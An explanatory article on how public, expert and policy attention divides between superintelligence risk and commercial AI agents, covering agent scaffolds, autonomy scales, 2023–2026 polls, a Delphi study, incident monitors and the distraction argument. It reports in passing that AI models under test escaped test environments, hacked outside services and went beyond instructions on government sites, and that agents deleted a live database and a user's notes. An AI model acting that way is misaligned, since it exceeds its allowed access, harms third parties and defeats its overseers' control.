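# Public and Policy Attention to Superintelligence Risk and to Commercial AI Agents

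## The two subjects and their terms

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) has two prominent subjects, superintelligence and AI agents. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists, and researchers disagree about whether or when one will. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting without approval for each step. Companies already sell agents to programmers, office workers and online shoppers, and AI developers run them in their own laboratories.

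A model, in this sense, is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and produces text, code or images in response to an input. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and present harms

Public debate usually pairs superintelligence with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the term "superintelligence". The two are distinct, since a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe without involving AI, and a superintelligence that people controlled well might make such catastrophes less likely. The worry that connects them is that a system better than people at planning,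 persuasion and engineering, but with different goals, might be impossible to correct or switch off.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems in use already do, such as fraud, discrimination, lost jobs or unauthorised actions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, similarly distinguishes between risks of the most capable systems that have documented harms and those that are more uncertain but could be severe. The documented harms include scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, although Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or serious these are.

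Agents are relevant to both present harms and existential risk, though a good deal of commentary associates them with the first and superintelligence with the second. Chatbots and image generators that are not agents cause much of the present harm, and arguments about existential risk mostly concern systems that act in the world, that is, more capable agents. An agent that deletes a customer's files causes present harm but may reveal nothing about the distant future. Some people will take an agent's escape from a test environment as a warning about what comes later, even if the agent does almost no damage.

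### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". (An LLM is a large language model, which produces text.) OpenAI's definition emphasizes the result for the customer, while Anthropic's emphasizes control of the process. Sellers use the word even more broadly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is applied to systems ranging from those that answer a single prompt to customer-support software that works through many steps.

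A model by itself only produces output. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory, instructions and a loop to run in. An agent product is an AI agent offered to customers, not one that a company is still training or testing. Several products can use the same model, and a company can run an agent internally for months before any customer sees it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the loop inside Codex, the company's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder in which the agent will work, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command and report the output. If the reply is a tool request,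 the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. A single instruction from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt keeps growing because it includes the whole history each time. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when it passes a threshold.

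For example, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold for software engineering and includes the full record of a small repair it made with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that time. The fault was in requests, a widely used library that lets Python programs fetch web pages. Another program had supplied the word GET, the standard command for fetching a page, as raw bytes instead of text. The library converted it badly, leaving a stray letter b and quotation marks in the command, and the fetch failed with a "not found" error.

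The agent received a user's report of this fault and a copy of the code. It first searched for sessions.py, the file mentioned in the report, and found two files with that name. In its next reply, the model judged that one was probably a by-product of building the software, and opened the other. The scaffold's file viewer displayed only the first 100 of 671 lines, and the faulty instruction was not among them, so the agent searched within the file, found a match at line 428 and jumped there. It then inserted a check that converts the command to text if it arrives as bytes. To test the repair, the agent wrote and ran a short script that sent a request in the way that had failed before, and received a success code. It deleted the script and submitted the change.

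The repair passed the project's tests, although an experienced maintainer would have used an existing library function that did the same conversion. Nobody intervened between the report and the submission. The model chose each step, using the scaffold's search and editing commands. The scaffold also automatically rejected edits with syntax errors and set a four-dollar spending limit, at which it would have submitted whatever edits existed. Agents in 2026 have far better models and many more tools, but Bolin's loop is recognisably the same.

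### Degrees of autonomy

In the repair, the agent acted alone from start to finish, but many agents do not. Engineers have long had scales for how independently a machine acts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines. The levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the role left to the user.

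| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent suggests steps or helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for consent in specified risky situations |
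| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user looks for the reports and datasets, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, revises it in response to comments, and carries it out. The user can pause the work and ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work. Level 1 software does not meet the definition of an agent above, because a person approves every step, though its sellers may well call it an agent.

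The model, the tools and the computer are the same at every level of the example. It illustrates the main claim of Feng and colleagues, that developers decide how autonomous an agent is and that autonomy does not follow automatically from capability. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run for weeks without supervision and be harmless, whereas one with a web browser, a command line and a user's passwords could do serious damage even if it often stopped to check with the user.

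Mitchell and colleagues instead rate systems by how much the model's output determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks which tool to use and whether to continue, and at the top level it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people grows with each level and that developers should not build the top level at all. The two scales can rate the same system differently. The 2024 repair agent wrote and ran a script, which fits the description of full autonomy in Mitchell and colleagues' table. But in the text they reserve the term for code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and the repair agent worked within a fixed set of commands and a budget. A claim that an agent is "fully autonomous" therefore means little unless the speaker names the scale.

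Commercial practice has been moving up the scale that Feng and colleagues describe. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming agent, would by default stop asking users to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check reviews the actions, letting safe ones proceed and blocking risky ones while the agent looks for another route. In October the company extended the arrangement to most of its Claude apps. These changes shift the user's role from approving actions towards watching them. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That is plausible, because people who must click "approve" a hundred times a day tend to stop reading, but Anthropic sells the product it tested.

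Users do not always know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they were unsure how far it would go in carrying them out.

### From the open letters to the incidents of 2026

The two subjects reached a mass audience within weeks of each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. About a week later Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, free software that ran GPT-4 in a loop and gave it web search and access to files. Hobbyists adopted it immediately, although it often repeated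 steps without making progress. An anonymous user named one copy ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Agents became a commercial category more slowly. According to Mitchell and colleagues, companies began marketing them at the end of 2024. OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for the customer, in January 2025 and the first command-line version of Codex that April. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, shows a rise in both Google searches and scholarly papers about agents.

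Over the same months, the term "superintelligence" moved from philosophy books into company plans and petitions. Meta named a new research division after it in June 2025, and in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning.

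The two subjects overlapped in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services it did not name. OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic reported that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the models were under test rather than products that customers had bought.

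Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported another escape from a test environment the weekend before. By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, expected to open that month or in January.

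In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents reliably completed some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December, the best agents, working alone or in large teams, were often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, and a system that can break into another company's computers may still botch an ordinary office assignment.

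### Three open questions

The two subjects may compete for attention, which here means a scarce share of worry, news coverage, money or official time. Each of these must be measured separately. Critics of the extinction warnings allege crowding out, in which a rise in attention to one issue causes a fall in attention to another. Attention to one subject could also raise attention to the other, since a single breach in 2026 drew notice both as a present harm and as a sign of future danger.

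It is also debatable whether agent products add anything to what AI can do. GPT-4 Turbo already had the knowledge of Python that the repair required, but it could not have opened the file without a scaffold. One can describe the product as a new capability or as a way to use an existing one, and that choice affects whether one concludes that selling agents brings more dangerous systems closer.

A headline can call the same event an escape, a hack or a failed test. Each is a case of framing, which means describing something in a way that emphasizes some of its features, causes and remedies over others. "Escape" suggests a creature with a will of its own, "hack" suggests a crime with a victim, and "failed test" suggests an engineering fault that somebody could fix. Most people will never watch an agent work through its loop, so words like these may strongly influence what they expect of more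 advanced AI.

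## How attention is measured and how it is divided

Each kind of attention is measured differently. Polls measure worry, while news coverage and web searches show how prominent a subject is. Grants and research budgets show where money goes, and hearings, summits and bills show how officials spend their time. A complaint that superintelligence gets "too much attention" may be true of only some of these kinds.

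### Four measures and what they miss

Worry is the easiest form of attention to measure and the least limited, because a respondent can be very concerned about ten things at once. High worry about one risk therefore does not imply low worry about the rest. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which respondents did not have to choose between priorities. About 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

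Polls can also record people's reaction to a question more than a lasting concern. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Far more people said they were concerned about AI causing extinction than thought it was likely to happen.

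Salience is scarcer, because a front page has room for only a few stories. It is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows a rise in Google searches for agents, but these include searches by people who fear agents, people who want to buy one and students writing essays. News counts have a similar weakness, since an admiring product review and a report of a security breach each count as one article.

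Funding is slow to reflect changes in attention because funders commit money years ahead, and budget headings rarely match the subjects in dispute. In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether models can help with weapons or hacking and whether they might escape control, and they run many of those tests on agents. Its budget could reasonably count as spending on superintelligence, agents or crime. Grant totals also leave out what AI companies spend on making their own products safe.

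Officials have limited time, but a count of their meetings or bills reveals little about what those covered. Britain hosted the first of the international AI summits, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. A count of these summits would show steady official interest, but their titles suggest that catastrophic risk became a smaller part of that interest. Agents have also reached summit agendas. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists a paper on agentic AI among the documents for a ministerial summit, alongside papers on AI incidents and venture capital. This puts the subject before ministers, though they may have spent no time on it.

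One measure of attention can rise without the others, because different people control them and respond to different pressures. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 67% disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI. Trump still opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

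Worry may also have little political effect until an event makes it salient. Pollsters talking to The Argument, an American magazine, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the court overturned the ruling in 2022. One of the pollsters, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that it would take a crisis to give AI the same prominence. If that is right, a poll taken before a crisis could measure opinion correctly but understate its political force.

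### Worry in the polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults, came out on 30 September, soon after a series of warnings about rogue agents. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

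When Quinnipiac then asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

Quinnipiac's question asked whether a person or a machine would be responsible for harm to humanity, so the 52–33 split doesn't show whether Americans worry more about present harms or superintelligence. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus would belong to the human side, although the result could be an existential catastrophe. A shopping agent that emptied a customer's bank account would not clearly fit either option. More than a third of Americans may worry about agents, because anyone who feared both had to pick the greater fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would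 act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33% because CBS asked about that worry directly.

Other polls that month found widespread alarm. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. Yet few people wanted to give up the technology. CBS found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

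Everyday worries were also high, and they look more stable. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March. The March poll also found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The steady figure on daily life gives no sign that the September alarm about rogue agents displaced everyday worries, although only experiments can test this properly.

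Concern about extinction rose unevenly after 2023. YouGov repeated its question that November with 1,989 US adults and found 43% very or somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36% concerned on a very similar question. The increase came later, mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by 2026.

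Conservatives barely moved while liberals rose by 19 percentage points. Party loyalty may explain some of this, since a Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican who opposed slowing AI was president in 2026. But the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll for *The Economist*, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Ortutay and Sanders, by contrast, found agreement across parties that AI was moving too fast and that the government should keep it under control.

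A year earlier, in October 2025, Travis M. ran a broader survey for the research group Clearer Thinking, asking people in the United States about 16 AI concerns. Political leaning had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Either opinion polarised in the following year, or averaging over 16 concerns hid a divide on one or two of them.

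Chapman University's annual survey of American fears covers a wider range of topics, including war, illness and money troubles as well as AI. The university collected its 2026 data in the spring, before the alarm of September. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI fears entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI damaging the environment ranked eighteenth, just after high medical bills, and fears about AI replacing workers and harming personal relationships also made the top 25. All of these are harms to institutions, livelihoods and relationships. People who ranked them highly may also have feared extinction, but these items do not measure that fear.

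Chapman also found that heavy users of AI worried less about it. An earlier YouGov poll found the reverse: 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. The two results may not conflict, because someone who uses a chatbot every day could stop fearing for the economy and still take extinction seriously. People who used AI often in its early years were also probably an unusual group.

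### Where the questions put agents

Pollsters rarely ask about agent products specifically. They usually include agents under a broader phrase, which steers answers towards either superintelligence risk or commercial agents, or blurs the two together.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Where agents fit |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, since 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Nowhere by name; any route to extinction counts |
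| Quinnipiac University Poll, survival | "Future AI systems" threatening human survival | Agents already on sale fall outside the wording |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, comparison | People using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous agents doing so | Agents stand for machines acting alone; a criminal's agent belongs with people |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Present and future agents both count, unnamed |
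| Ortutay and Sanders, on AP-NORC | The government keeping AI under human control | A coding agent and a superintelligence both count |
| Marketplace, on Chapman | AI harming politics, the economy and other parts of life | Agents count only through their effects |

Of these questions, only Quinnipiac's comparison uses the word "agent", and in a sense closer to rogue AI than to office software. Someone who has only used agents to book flights would have to set that experience aside to answer as Quinnipiac intended. The AP-NORC wording, by contrast, is too broad. "Human control" could mean preventing a machine takeover or requiring a clerk to approve an automated refund, and the 8 in 10 who supported it surely included people with each meaning in mind.

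Small changes to the subject or verb of a survey question change what a percentage means. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI. In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. In Britain in September 2026, YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question measures plausibility, and someone could answer "realistic" without being concerned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that worry was growing in Britain too, but the British percentage on realism is not directly comparable with the American one on concern.

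### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) provides a more detailed comparison by specialists. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers a survey anonymously, sees the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. About 214 experts completed all three.

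The experts considered 24 risks. For each one within their own expertise, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable collapse of rights or democracy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption of "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

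| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order of the five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. But experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. That list includes both risks people associate with advanced AI and risks they associate with the present.

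A separate question comes closer to measuring how experts divide their attention, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose at most three as top concerns for the next five years. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of the panel), followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have responded to how prominent some risks were outside their own fields, or to concerns that the severity scale did not capture.

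The probabilities need some discounting. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the panel rated risks in their own specialities, where they may be most alarmed. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with proven records. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but for a much larger disaster, with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths than one million. The panel also gave its last answers before the agent incidents of 2026, which might have changed those answers.

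The study cannot show how experts divide their concern between superintelligence and agents, because neither has its own category. The severity scale puts an existential threat to humanity in the same top level as a $100 billion loss, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes far less severe than extinction. The category "multi-agent risks" covers problems that arise when several agents interact, such as collusion or a chain of failures. Raters would probably classify a single agent deleting a database as a lack of capability or robustness. They might put an agent that broke out of a test environment under dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals, and one taken over by a hacker under security vulnerabilities. Adding up those categories would not give a total for agents, since each also covers systems that are not agents.

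### What the news counts contain

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is an automated count of news coverage. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI has led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. The system relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By 5 December 2026 the OECD had logged about 19,660 incidents and hazards, about 700 more than it had around 10 November.

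Such totals can exaggerate the growth of interest in harm, because AI news of every kind has also been growing. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, used the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of media reports that volunteers help to compile. Reports there rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a January conference presentation on the OECD monitor, found that incidents had stayed stable as a share of AI events in the news. According to the monitor's website, that share is now falling.

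Coverage has also shifted between kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some gained share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and labour market disruption among the themes that gained share. Xavier adds that media reports are an incomplete measure of harm but can give early warning of what will concern the public and policymakers.

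The monitor is not well suited to finding agents. Its entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 have labels for the system's task and level of autonomy but none for agents, and the autonomy label is not a reliable substitute. An entry about an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website has the label "high-action autonomy", but so does one about a proposed Bulgarian system for flagging disability decisions for review, which is not an agent in the sense used here. The entry about Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes during an editing task is labelled as low autonomy, with chatbots and content generation as the task, so a search for high autonomy would miss it.

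Superintelligence is even harder to find in a count of incidents, because it cannot cause one before it exists. An open letter about extinction would not be counted either, because it is not an event in which a system did damage. Incident counts therefore tend to make coverage look more focused on present harms than it is, and they cannot show how many articles discuss each subject.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 into categories, including one for failures of agents and similar workflow software. That category had seven incidents, including one in which a programming agent deleted a company's live database. Scams using fabricated images, video or voices were the largest group, with 22, followed by political misinformation, with 16. Chatbots and AI companions accounted for nine.

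Seven of 109 incidents is about 6%, but the true proportion could be higher or lower. Atherton filed some cases that involved agents under cybersecurity because somebody had used the system maliciously. Counting all five cybersecurity cases as agent cases would raise the total to 12, or 11%. The 109 are the incidents added to the database in those months, and many happened earlier. Atherton had been searching news from southeastern Europe for cases missing from the database, and at least nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. If he had searched programmers' forums instead, agents might have made up a much larger share.

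## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Polls and news counts show how attention is divided at one moment, but not whether one subject gained at the other's expense. Critics of the extinction warnings believe the warnings have drawn attention from present harms. This view, known as the distraction argument, became common in mid-2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. A *Nature* editorial that June argued that talk of AI destroying humanity hindered regulation of the harms AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "ghost story" that hijacked attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted to stop speculative predictions from crowding out nearer problems, so the argument appealed to at least one large AI developer as well as to the industry's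 critics.

The argument has three premises:

1. Attention is finite, so more of it for one subject means less for something else.
2. The attention that extinction receives comes from present harms, and not from matters outside AI.
3. Present harms deserve that attention more.

Talk of extinction is a harmful distraction only if it takes attention from present harms and those harms deserve that attention more. If extinction stories replaced celebrity gossip or admiring reviews of new chatbots, present harms would get no less attention. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept that the warnings take attention from fraud and discrimination, and welcome the change. Which risks deserve more attention depends on how probable and how bad each one is, and measuring attention cannot determine either.

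Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw anyone away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction also grew, but they think ChatGPT more likely caused both. They judge the argument largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction could occur. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

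### How scarce attention is

In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues almost exactly matched the emphasis each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news they used. McCombs and Shaw called this agenda-setting, meaning that the news influences which issues people consider important, even where it does not change their opinions. The match could also have meant that editors were following their audience. But Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later showed altered newscasts to volunteers, who then gave more importance to the problems they had seen more of.

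In 1992, Jian-Hua Zhu added to agenda-setting theory the claim that issues compete for a fixed amount of public attention, so one issue's gain is another's loss. He tested this on the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession in the United States and found some evidence of competition. Research of this kind often relies on polls that ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Because the question asks for one answer, issues compete in the results whether or not they compete for people's attention. Such polls might also hide competition within a subject. A pollster would probably file a fear of extinction and a fear of deepfakes under "AI", so the two would appear to rise together.

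*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is also optimistic about a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue starts to cause alarm. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of concern keep operating.

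In 1985, B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood looked for such cycles in the history of US federal agencies. They found them, but also found that governments kept reorganising agencies after public interest had peaked. Environmental concern, Downs's own example, faded in the 1970s and rose again in the late 1980s. Extinction has drawn at least two bursts of attention, in spring 2023 and September 2026, which loosely fits the cycle. If Downs was right about institutions, the distraction argument depends less on a few months of headlines than on what officials founded or funded during them.

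The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. This is closer to what most people mean by distraction. Early evidence supported the theory. Argentine farmers who became more worried about the climate worried less about politics, and concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008.

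The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Although people thought climate change about as serious as before, they discussed it much less on Twitter, where the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

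Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence of a finite pool of worry. Weber, who originated the theory, was one of the researchers.

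A severe threat might even make people worry more about other threats. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. The difference persisted after adjustment for age, sex and region. People who reported a large but not total impact, however, were no more worried than those who reported little. This was also a single survey, and generally anxious people may report both a greater impact from the war and more worry about extreme weather.

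Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe a recent contrary result, an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Climate policies cost money, and people may see spending as limited in a way that worry is not. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that attention is finite when attention is measured by tweets and front pages, but gives it little support when attention is measured by worry.

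### Three experiments with headlines

Even where attention is scarce, talk of extinction could draw it from any topic, not necessarily from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

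Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms to society or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

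The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Results in bold remained statistically significant after the correction described below, and a dash means the article does not report that result.

| What people rated (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
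| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

As expected, the extinction headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause extinction, by about a quarter of a point. Most of the other rows are slightly positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had drawn concern away from present harms. In Study 1, the headlines also made people think AI significantly more capable of causing immediate harm.

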